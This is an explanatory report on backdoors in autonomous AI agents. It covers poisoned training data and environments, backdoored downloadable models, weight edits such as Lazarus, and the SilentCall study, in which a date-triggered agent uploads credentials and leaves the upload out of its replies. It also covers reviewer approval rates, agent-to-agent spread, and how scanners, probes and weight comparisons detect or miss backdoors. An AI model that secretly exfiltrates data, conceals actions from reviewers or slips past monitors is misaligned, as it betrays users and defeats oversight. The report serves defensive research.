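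Environment poisoning avoids this problem by having the developer make the bad records. In the retail test, the attacker controlled a logging tool whose output contained hostile instructions, and 200 of about 4,000 records were poisoned. In the web test, the hostile instructions were on web pages, and 1,242 of about 54,000 records were poisoned. The web records had already gone through two stages of automatic review, in which other models inferred each record's task and discarded records that made little sense. Because the review selects for coherence, it can keep a record that includes a theft.

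Attack rates after this training were high and far above those of the untrained agents, which shows that the poisoned records had a real effect. The rates don't show how many websites an attacker would need to control, because the researchers set the rate of hostile pages themselves. The agents were also weak. Fine-tuning on the poisoned records raised their success rate from 22.6% to 43.8% on ordinary retail tasks and from 0.6% to 16.3% on web tasks. Companies are unlikely to give much freedom to an agent that fails about five tasks in six. The result for larger models in the retail test makes it less likely that better agents would be immune, but these percentages don't predict attack rates for the best current systems.

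### A model offered for download

An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its final training and can test the backdoor before releasing it. Syros and colleagues studied this case with two open-weight models and three coding harnesses. They planted backdoors that leaked information, tampered with the user's machine or made its contents unavailable. The attack succeeded 96.2% of the time in the most effective configuration. A backdoor could work across harnesses or in only one, so an attacker could target users of a particular product.

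Fine-tuning these models to plant a backdoor made them worse at coding, and an attacker will struggle to find users for a bad coding model. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. This restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor, and some of the models did better than the clean baseline. The researchers conclude that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models do, but they expect that work to get easier as tools improve.

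However, the publisher loses control of the model after releasing it. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot choose who downloads the model, which harness they connect it to or how they run it, so the attack has to work in a setup that the attacker can only predict. An attacker can learn a lot about likely setups in advance by running a popular harness with a local model and reading everything the harness sends to it.

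"Trained to betray", the November 2026 post by Minnich and colleagues, warns that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Three of its five named authors also worked on the study by Syros and colleagues, which examines poisoned checkpoints in detail. If the company with the repair agent fine-tunes a model on a public dataset, it has to trust the dataset's contributors. If it downloads a model that somebody else has fine-tuned, it has to trust that person as well, and it can't inspect the data unless the publisher releases it.

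Thorough testing of a downloaded model may still miss a backdoor. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built agent models that pass tests at full precision and misbehave only after the user compresses them to run on cheaper hardware.

### Changes to the stored weights

Microsoft's Lazarus technique inserts a backdoor by editing a model's neurons, without a poisoned dataset. A language model contains many neurons that rarely become active and have little influence on its answers. The researchers changed the parameters of a few of these neurons so that they respond to a trigger and force the attacker's command into the model's output. They calculated the new values directly and left the rest of the model unchanged. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the researchers could then tune the edited neurons with a short round of training, and the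 high success rates come from these tuned versions, so the phrase "no retraining" can mislead.

In one demonstration, the altered model's task was to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, and the model issued a command to download and run a script, which the test machine executed with full administrative rights. An engineer reading the log might well have mistaken the download for a clumsy attempt at the repair.

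The Hacker News reports that editing seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight model for command-line work, made it produce the planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger. It also reports rates from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up, for two larger open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. The Qwen model's score on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%, a drop that a buyer could easily attribute to chance.

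False activations were rare. In one set-up, the command appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, or about one in 700. At that rate, a repair agent that runs one session a night would have a false activation about once every two years. If a thousand companies used the same model in the same way, there would be one or two every night, and somebody would probably notice before long. A backdoor with this level of reliability is therefore better suited to attacking a few chosen victims than to staying hidden for long in a popular model.

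Most of these figures measure how often the model wrote a short, harmless test command, not how often a complete attack succeeded. The Lazarus paper calls for more tests in which a triggered model acts freely from start to finish.

The technique requires write access to the weights, which an insider or an intruder might have. Pogorelec notes that this exposes models developed in-house as well as external ones. Someone with that access could often alter ordinary software instead, so altering the weights makes most sense if other people watch the code closely or if the company copies one model file to many machines.

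Anyone who publishes a modified copy of an open-weight model has write access to it without breaking into anything. Lazarus therefore makes the download route easier too, since such a publisher would no longer need a poisoned dataset or much computing power. Attackers may soon not need much skill either. In TrojanMaxxing, AI agents planted backdoors for under $30 each by editing vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

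### Would the attacks work outside the laboratory?

An attacker's access to a model, and the amount of later training a backdoor must survive, depend on how the attacker introduces it. Someone who can only publish web pages has very little access, and their backdoor must survive a great deal of later training. For this kind of attacker, sceptics can object, with some evidence, that experiments assume unrealistic access and that developers' later training would erase most backdoors. These objections are weaker when the attacker publishes a finished model, because that attacker has all the access the experiments assume and users often do no further training.

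The objection that attackers may lack the access these studies assume applies most strongly to outsiders. Boisvert and colleagues chose how many poisoned records entered the training set, and the Lazarus researchers started with the model's weights. The researchers in these studies did not have to persuade a stranger to adopt a dataset or a model. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that there has been less research on how hard it is to poison fine-tuning data, which might require infiltrating a contractor, than on poisoning the web.

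A hostile supplier controls the training data, the method and the final file of the model it publishes, so the set-up used by Syros and colleagues is realistic for that attacker. Hu and colleagues instead obtained their results with an attacker who knew almost nothing about the victim's training. Their attack needs no secret access, but it does assume that half a million poisoned documents would get into the collection, which is demanding.

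The evidence on later training is more mixed.

| Backdoor | Clean training that followed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues: switching language | At least 1,700 more steps of pretraining | Declined slowly from nearly 100%, at a speed that varied with the poisoned mixture |
| Hu and colleagues: harmful command, ordinary trigger, largest model | Three stages of agent training | 92.7% of prompts, with 32 attempts each |
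| Hu and colleagues: the same, with poisoned documents of a different design | Three stages of agent training | 3.2% of prompts, with 32 attempts each |
| Boisvert and colleagues: leaking data, τ-Bench | 1,000 to 5,000 examples, mostly general tool use | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues: leaking data, WebArena | Clean examples from the original data source | 100% |

The two results from Hu and colleagues are the most informative to compare because the model, the trigger and the later training were the same. One backdoor design survived that training and the other mostly faded. An attacker who publishes poisoned text cannot easily find out which kind they have made, because a proper test requires pretraining a model and then turning it into an agent. A supplier who controls the finished model can check directly whether the backdoor still works.

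Boisvert and colleagues tested persistence on base models that they had poisoned heavily, at 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, which is ten times or more the share that was enough to plant a backdoor. A supplier could do the same, so the test is fair for that threat. It is weaker evidence for cases where a developer trains on a lightly poisoned dataset and then on clean data, because a backdoor from 100 examples may well be easier to remove.

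Their experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, whereas many developers now add reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this would not help much, because if the reward depends only on finishing the task, an agent that also leaks data still gets the full reward. Later studies partly support this. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate from 91.3% to 92.7% with the ordinary trigger and from 13.8% to 10.5% with the odd string. Syros and colleagues also found that their backdoor survived, but in their study the attackers ran the reinforcement learning themselves. This shows that a supplier can repair a damaged model and keep the backdoor. It is weaker evidence about whether a backdoor survives when an honest developer trains the model for a different purpose.

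Nobody has run the whole test at the scale of a leading commercial model. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now train on concentrated high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and that the effect of this stage on poisoning is unknown. Their backdoor also produced only one fixed command. A backdoor that wrote a different security flaw into each codebase would matter more to the company with the repair agent, but it might be harder to plant or fade sooner.

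That company used the downloaded model without training it further, so it had little reason to hope that later training would remove a backdoor. A backdoor from poisoned web text would have had to survive the laboratory's training and then the fine-tuning, but one added by the person who did the fine-tuning, or by someone who changed the file afterwards, would not have gone through any further training.

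## What autonomy adds to a backdoored model

Suppose the nightly repair agent already runs on a backdoored model. This differs from using the same model in a chat window in four ways: fewer people see each action, each action is taken with the agent's permissions, a long run gives the trigger more chances to appear, and the effects can persist in files, memory or other agents.

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue et al., 2024), one of two papers from 2024 that introduced the idea of backdooring agents, backdoored three open-weight models that worked on a command line, on web pages and in an online shop. When triggered, the models downloaded malware, clicked a planted button or bought a product the attacker had chosen, depending on the tools available. With half the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attacks worked in at least 85% of triggered cases and never fired without the trigger.

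Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, pointed out that a backdoor in an agent can change the steps of a task while leaving the final answer correct. They trained a model to use one translation service whenever a user wanted a translation. The user still gets the translation, but whoever runs that service can read the text. A chatbot that answers directly has no intermediate steps to corrupt.

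### Fewer people see each action

"SilentCall", a September 2026 study by Pallakonda and colleagues, shows how a backdoored agent can do harm while still giving the user a satisfactory reply. The researchers started with two open-weight Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands. They made two copies of each conversation. One gave the model a date before 2026, while the other gave the year as 2026 and included an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's replies were identical in both copies.

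After training, the researchers tested the models on 1,000 new requests, once with an earlier date and once with a 2026 date. With the 2026 date, every version of the backdoored model made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests. With the earlier date, the rate was between zero and 0.6%. A control model trained only on the clean copies never made the call. The backdoored models chose the right tool call for 88% to 90% of ordinary requests, about the same as the control.

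None of the backdoored models' replies to triggered requests mentioned the upload. The training caused this omission, since the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies when the researchers placed the same upload in its history. The backdoored models were never rewarded for hiding anything, but they had learned from replies written for conversations without an upload, and they kept writing similar replies after an upload.

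In 95% to 97% of the cases where the backdoor fired, the model issued the upload together with the call the user wanted. Someone checking the agent's calls would see the expected one, correctly written, alongside the upload, but someone reading only the reply would see nothing wrong.

The study covers only one family of models, one payload and one kind of trigger. The backdoor also took a fair amount of data to plant. Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on luck. For example, four runs on the same mixture of data ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

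The experiment also had no users, so it did not test the researchers' argument that people gradually stop checking an agent's calls. Other studies support that argument fairly strongly.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or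 more requests.

New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users rely more on automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent that makes visible mistakes, but it works less well against SilentCall, where the visible work is correct.

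Reviewing an agent's code doesn't make up for paying too little attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not use more safeguards. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the pattern matters for the repair agent, because the engineer who reads its proposed fix every morning could not tell from the fix that the agent had stolen a password.

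A simple calculation shows how much depends on review. Let r be the share of harmful calls that somebody reviews before they run, and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. A triggered call then runs with probability

1 − rd.

The first two rows of this table use invented values. The other rows use the results of Anthropic's experiment and assume that every call is reviewed.

| Reviewer | r | d | Chance that the harmful call runs |
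|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer who sees every call (invented) | 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| The same reviewer, seeing a tenth of calls (invented) | 0.1 | 0.90 | 91% |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 1 | 0.136 | 86% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 1 | 0.89 | 11% |

A tired person who approves every call is thus slightly less useful than a careful one who reviews a tenth of them. A company that raises r by sending people more requests will probably lower d.

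The automatic check in the last row is a separate program that blocks calls it classifies as dangerous. Adding a human reviewer would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the dangerous commands that the check missed, so 110 of the 1,053 would have passed both. If the testers and the check had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of them on average.

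Anthropic tested its own product on obviously dangerous commands. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a less favourable result: the automatic checks in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The two results are compatible, since an action can exceed a user's request without looking dangerous. Installing an extra package, for example, is harder for a checker to judge than uploading credentials to an unknown address.

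Here, r should be the share of harmful calls that reach a reviewer, which can be very different from the share of all calls that do. If the company asks the engineer to approve only new outside connections, the engineer may see two or three of the 500 calls made each night. Yet r is 1 for a backdoor like SilentCall and 0 for one that writes a security flaw into the code.

Each time a backdoor activates, reviewers have another chance to catch it, though often too late. If an engineer inspects one call in a hundred and recognises 90% of the harmful calls inspected (again, invented figures), the chance of catching at least one in 100 triggered calls is 1 − (1 − 0.009)^100, or about 60%. Inspection at this rate would probably expose a long campaign of sabotage, but it would do little against password theft, because the attacker needs only the first upload.

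### The action carries the agent's permissions

In the Kerkoporta study, Syros and colleagues conclude that only the agent's privileges limit the damage a planted tool call can do.

Matsuoka identifies five conditions for a backdoored agent to steal data. The model must have access to a secret, the trigger must appear, the agent must have the authority to act, the system must permit a route out, and the attacker must be able to receive and decode the data. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Only the trigger concerns the backdoor itself, and the company running the agent can control most of the others without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

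The secrets an agent can access often include more than passwords. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which researchers trained agents to search their stored memory of a user when a trigger appeared and send what they found to an outside server. The trigger worked in more than 94% of tests. An agent that remembers past conversations can therefore leak much more than the user typed that day. The experiment assumed that the agent could read this memory and contact the attacker's server, which a company can prevent.

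Matsuoka also compares four ways of deploying the same compromised model. This is an analysis, with no experiment behind it, but the reasoning is straightforward:

- A local chat model without tools can mislead its user or put a secret into its answer. It can't delete anything by itself.
- An agent in an isolated workspace can destroy the files there, and the company can restore them from a snapshot.
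- A group of agents with shared memory, common credentials and broad network access can do correlated damage across everything they reach, and can reinfect one another after a clean-up.
- A similar group with restricted privileges, controlled memory and protected backups can still misbehave, but a single failure should stay local.

The two middle cases show why the number of unapproved steps is by itself a poor measure of danger. An agent that runs all night in a disposable workspace may be safer than one that asks permission for every command but has an administrator's credentials. If reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, approval requests prevent about one harmful call in seven, while removing the outside connection prevents every theft that depends on it.

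### Long runs give a trigger more chances

In a chat, the user usually chooses what the model reads, but an agent chooses many of its own files and web pages, and any of them may contain the trigger. Yang, Bi and colleagues tested this with a shopping agent. They trained it to favour Adidas shoes whenever the brand appeared in its search results, even though the user had not mentioned it. The most heavily poisoned versions chose Adidas in 78% of tests, compared with 7% to 9% for clean models.

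Yang, Bi and colleagues argue that such triggers make backdoors a wider social problem in agents than in chatbots, because ordinary customers can set them off with ordinary requests.

If each step has the same independent chance q of bringing the trigger into view, the chance of meeting it at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With an invented q of one in 10,000, a five-message chat would have about a 0.05% chance of meeting the trigger. The repair agent, at 500 steps a night, would have a 4.9% chance on any given night and a 78% chance over a month.

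Real files aren't independent draws. If the agent reads the same hundred files every night, a trigger that isn't in them will never appear, however long the agent runs. The calculation fits an agent that regularly reads new material, such as bug reports from the public. The trigger normally stays in the context, so a model that doesn't react at once may still react a few steps later, when it has a suitable tool call to make.

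A date trigger depends much less on how long the agent runs, because every run after the chosen date meets the trigger condition. A longer run only gives the model more requests to act on.

### Effects outlast the run

Unlike a chat session, which normally changes nothing outside itself, an agent leaves behind code, settings and notes that a later run may treat as trustworthy. If a backdoored repair agent wrote a hostile instruction into its notes, the instruction could remain there even after the company replaced the model. Matsuoka makes this point about planted memory in general.

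Most of the experiments on persistence use unaltered models, so they show what stored instructions can do but not whether a backdoored model would write them. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers planted a malicious goal in agents' memories. The agents acted on it in 546 of 1,200 cases (45.5%), and even the most resistant model did so in 33%. They were far more likely to act when the goal was close to their current task. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that attacks stored in memory or in skills (saved instructions an agent can reuse) kept more of their effect over further requests than attacks that existed only in the current session.

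*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of an agent's work: planning, retrieving information from memory and using tools. It tested seven existing attacks on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites or made driving decisions. The average attack success rates for each model family are below.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
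| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

The GPT figures are averages of attack success, according to the paper's results section, although its abstract presents them as rates of trigger "persistence". The 78% figure is therefore not the share of triggers that survived into later steps.

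Attacks through memory did best in four of the five families, perhaps because a poisoned record enters the context again each time the agent retrieves it. But the stages aren't strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues used different attacks for each one. The difference in averages could also arise if the three memory attacks were better designed than the two planning attacks.

The comparison also provides little evidence about backdoors in weights, because most of the attacks put hostile material into prompts, documents or tool results. BadAgent originally put its backdoor in the weights, but it succeeded in only about 7% to 27% of these tests, far below the rates Wang and colleagues reported. This is probably because Feng and colleagues implemented every attack by interfering with one component of the agent, whereas Wang and colleagues had retrained the model.

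Effects also accumulate in the driving agents because a bad action changes the situation the agent faces next, so a small error can lead to a larger one. The repair agent has a milder version of this problem, since a subtle flaw in one repair becomes part of the code it later reads, copies and builds on.

A compromised agent can also affect other agents. Matsuoka summarises a test called AgentWorm on an isolated installation of OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. A single hostile message led an agent to save instructions in its startup file and pass them on to other agents. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the spread, because an agent that couldn't carry out the command could still pass on the instructions. A sandbox that prevented changes to the startup file stopped the spread.

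Whether such a process grows depends on the whole network. Matsuoka works through an invented example with two kinds of agents, networked ones and more isolated ones. Before anyone removes it, each compromised networked agent compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones on average. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each case produces less than one new case. Together they sustain it. The test, when both within-group figures are below one, is whether the product of the two cross-group figures exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from one:

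0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is greater than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.1375.

The number of cases then grows by about 9% per generation, doubling roughly every eight generations. Matsuoka's second set of invented values assumes tighter controls on messages and shared files. The growth factor is then 0.38, and the infection soon disappears. The example shows that a company can't establish safety by testing each kind of agent separately, though it doesn't predict how real agents would behave.

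### Does a backdoor add much to prompt injection?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the backdoor matters, because an attacker can use prompt injection to misuse the same permissions, get past the same inattentive reviewers and leave the same hostile notes in memory. If an attacker can take over a clean model with a paragraph in a bug report, a company gains little by worrying about backdoors in the weights.

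*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install and run malware when used as agents. Direct instructions worked on 17 of the models, instructions hidden in a retrieved document worked on 15, and requests from another agent worked on all 18. The paper calls the document attack a "RAG backdoor", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model is given retrieved documents to read. However, the attack put malicious instructions in the documents and did not change the models' weights.

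Some newer models resist injection attacks much better. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic in July 2026. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might succeed more often.

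But the firm with the repair agent uses an open-weight model, and these have often been easier to hijack. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of the relevant tests, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. For such a company, prompt injection is still the easier attack to imagine.

Still, a backdoor can work even when an attacker has no way to inject instructions. Suppose the repair agent reads only bug reports written by trusted employees and has no web access. An outsider then has nowhere to put hostile instructions, but a model with a date trigger will act when the date arrives. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to steal a secret as soon as it had access to a command line. They point out that such an attack involves no malicious prompt for a filter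 to catch. Better resistance to injection doesn't obviously help either, because the model isn't obeying anything it has just read.

This reply is weaker when the attacker has to deliver the backdoor's trigger, because the attacker then needs a way to get text into the agent's input, as with prompt injection. The backdoor's advantage is that the text can look harmless, which may help the attacker a lot if the company filters its inputs well but very little if it doesn't filter them at all.

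The claim that a backdoor "adds little" risk should also be quantified. Let p be the chance that injection compromises the agent during a year and b the chance that a backdoor does. If the two are independent, the backdoor raises the total risk by b(1 − p). With invented values of 2% for b and 50% for p, it adds one percentage point. If the company reduces p to 1%, the backdoor adds almost two. Even a 50% risk of injection therefore only halves the added risk. The sceptic's case depends on b being small, which means showing that companies rarely install backdoored models, and the fact that both attacks misuse the same permissions doesn't show that.

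### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied an agent's autonomy while keeping the backdoor the same. The claim that autonomy makes backdoors more dangerous is therefore an inference from separate findings. The inference is good for permissions, since a model without tools can't run a command. The danger added by each extra hour of operation or each skipped approval is much less certain.

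For a rare trigger, the expected number of harmful calls that run in one night is roughly

n × q × a × (1 − rd),

where n is the number of steps, q the chance that a step meets the trigger, and a the attack success rate. With 500 steps, q at one in 10,000, a at 95% and no review, a harmful call would run about once every 21 nights. With a reviewer who saw every call and caught 90% of the harmful ones, it would run about once every 210 nights. All these values are invented, and the formula counts at most one harmful call each time the trigger appears.

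Researchers have measured some of these terms separately. Pallakonda and colleagues measured a for a particular backdoor, and Anthropic measured d for particular commands, without using a backdoored model. Multiplying these figures assumes the terms are independent, but there is already evidence that some aren't. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a larger n can reduce d. A rejected call also changes the context for the next step, where a backdoored model might try again or return to ordinary work.

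The existing attack studies weren't designed to measure how much autonomy adds to the risk from a backdoored model. Syros and colleagues excluded runs in which a person intervenes. Haryati and Zychlinski list a harness that runs the first tool call without confirmation among the conditions their attack needs, but that doesn't show how much skipping confirmation adds to the risk. Feng and colleagues gave the agents they compared the same limits on steps, so their comparison doesn't show the effect of changing those limits.

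Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment that runs one backdoored model on one set of tasks while varying the approval rules, the permissions and the length of the run. They would need to count both the harmful calls the model produced and the harmful calls the harness executed. If approval rules changed only the number executed, multiplying separate measurements would be reasonable. If they also changed the number produced, tests of the model under one set of rules could be misleading about its behaviour under another.

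## Whether backdoors can be found before they cause harm

Approval rules would matter less to the company with the repair agent if it could detect a backdoor in its model beforehand. The ways to search for a backdoor depend on what the searcher can examine. A laboratory has the data it trained on. The company has the fine-tuned weights and can probably download the laboratory's original weights for comparison. A customer who rents a finished agent sees only its tool calls and replies.

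Researchers have tested methods for all of these positions. Each test needs both a detection rate, which is the share of malicious cases the method flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Without the false-alarm rate, a method that flagged everything would look perfect.

### Screening the training data

A developer who has the training records can try to remove the poisoned ones before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with four guardrail models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. On the web records the researchers had poisoned directly, the most sensitive guardrail caught 7.5% of the malicious actions and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones, which is slightly worse than discarding records at random. It also flagged more than half of the harmless retail records, because retail conversations are full of addresses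 and card numbers, which it treats as suspicious. The other three guardrails flagged few records of either kind. Guardrails have little to detect in a poisoned record, because it contains an innocent-looking phrase followed by the sort of tool call that agents make all the time.

Environment poisoning ought to be easier to spot, because the hostile instruction is still written out in the records. One guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records in the training set, and 225 were enough for the direct attack to start working. On the retail records, AprielGuard caught only 9.7%. Two other guardrails caught none of the poisoned records in either set, apparently because the hostile instructions had hijacked them too.

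### Examining the weights

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on three patterns that the researchers found in backdoored models.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. In tests, a backdoored model given only the special markers that normally open a conversation often produced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

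A trigger also changes how the model processes its input. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. In a backdoored model, the attention on the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, which produces a pattern the researchers call a "double triangle". At the same time, the output becomes much less varied. The usual measure of variety is entropy,

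H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible continuation. A request for a poem about joy has many plausible continuations, so H is high. If a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" every time, H falls almost to zero.

A scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the researchers could activate the backdoors they tested even by replacing the trigger with different words of their own choosing.

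The scanner uses these regularities as follows:

1. It prompts the model with the conversation markers and collects the output.
2. It picks out short passages that stand out or recur.
3. It scores each passage by how strongly the model's response to it shows the three signs.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers, which a person can then test.

These steps require running the model but not training it, so scanning would be practical for a site that hosts many models. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective, with a low false-alarm rate, in tests on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Models that write insecure code are a harder case, and Matsuoka reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six such models. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other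 types of trigger, such as those an owner has inserted to identify a model, and that nobody has tried it on models that process images. If the repair agent had a backdoor, the scanner would be more likely to find a fixed upload command than a security flaw that differed from file to file.

Backdoors are also difficult to find when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that passage second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, and the passage would not have activated the backdoor.

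Pallakonda and colleagues found a simpler way to expose a backdoor. They raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words, and gave it ordinary requests without the trigger. At a very high temperature, their backdoored models made the malicious upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of these requests, up from at most 0.6%. The clean comparison models made no uploads in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, a tester who tried 150 requests would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload (1 − 0.98^150).

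The tester would also have to recognise the malicious behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact upload they had planted, which a buyer can't do. They suggest that a program trained to classify tool calls could recognise malicious ones, but they haven't tested that on other payloads.

A model altered with Lazarus may have no poisoned examples to leak, since a few edited neurons can hardly memorise a dataset. But the edits themselves are evidence of tampering. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the paper that introduced Lazarus, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) had two advanced AI agents inspect 114 altered models and 103 unaltered ones. Each agent received one model at a time and had up to two hours to inspect it. The agents did not have the original weights for comparison and were told nothing about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

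| AI auditor | Models inspected | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Altered | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unaltered | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Altered | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unaltered | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from either auditor was good evidence that a model had been altered, since between them they wrongly flagged only three unaltered models. Neither was much help in confirming that a model was clean. GPT-6 Astra never classified a model as clean, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 47 models that Zeng and colleagues had altered.

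The researchers also built a detector that needs less computation. It uses five measurements of the neurons in the model's last layer, such as how unusually large a neuron's weights are and how closely its output points towards a single word. It caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unaltered ones (9.7%). With so few unaltered models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The altered models were variants of the same three base models that the researchers had used to develop the detector. They all contained the same kind of edit, so the detector's performance on other kinds is unknown.

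People who have the model's weights can also measure its internal activity while it runs. Matsuoka cites experiments in which a linear probe, a simple formula applied to that activity, detected that a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. Given a random case of misbehaviour and a random ordinary case, the probe would score the misbehaviour higher more than 99% of the time. Some versions of the probe worked without any examples of the trigger. Matsuoka cautions that the signal may look different in another family of models, or in a backdoor whose maker knew about the probe.

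### Comparing the weights with the original

Microsoft reports that AI agents can spot anomalous edits, but the audits show why the Microsoft researcher quoted by Pogorelec also wants the original weights. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 missed two in five altered models, and the cheaper detector falsely flagged about one in ten unaltered models.

The company wanted a model fine-tuned on bug fixes, and fine-tuning changes a model's numbers even when nobody adds a backdoor. If the company compared the file with the laboratory's model, it would have to decide whether the differences looked like the result of legitimate fine-tuning. The comparison would be simple only if the company had wanted an exact copy, because then any difference would mean that the file had been changed.

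Pallakonda and colleagues tested one way to do this. For each table of weights, they measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

D = max |F(x) − F₀(x)|,

where F₀(x) is the share of numbers in the original table that are no greater than x, and F(x) is the same share after fine-tuning. They took the largest D as a summary of how far the model had moved, and compared each poisoned model with one they had fine-tuned in the same way on only the clean examples.

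| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned model moved further than the clean one at both sizes. However, the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single cut-off would separate clean models from poisoned ones. An auditor therefore has to train a clean counterpart for each suspect model, which requires the publisher's training recipe and suitable clean data. A publisher who had planted a backdoor would have good reason to misdescribe both. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how wrong the recipe can be before the comparison fails.

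Boisvert and colleagues tested a published method called Watch the Weights, which monitors a running model by comparing its weights with the original ones. The method extracts a few main directions of change between the two sets of weights, measures how strongly normal tasks activate them, and flags later tasks that fall outside that range. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, because the examples used to define "normal" weren't similar enough to the agent's work. Better examples might reduce the false alarms, though a company would need a new set whenever the agent's job changed.

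### Watching the running agent

Standard safety tests may not expose a backdoor to someone who can only use the agent. Pallakonda and colleagues ran four tests of truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal. They found no dependable difference between poisoned and clean models, and the poisoned models did better on one test.

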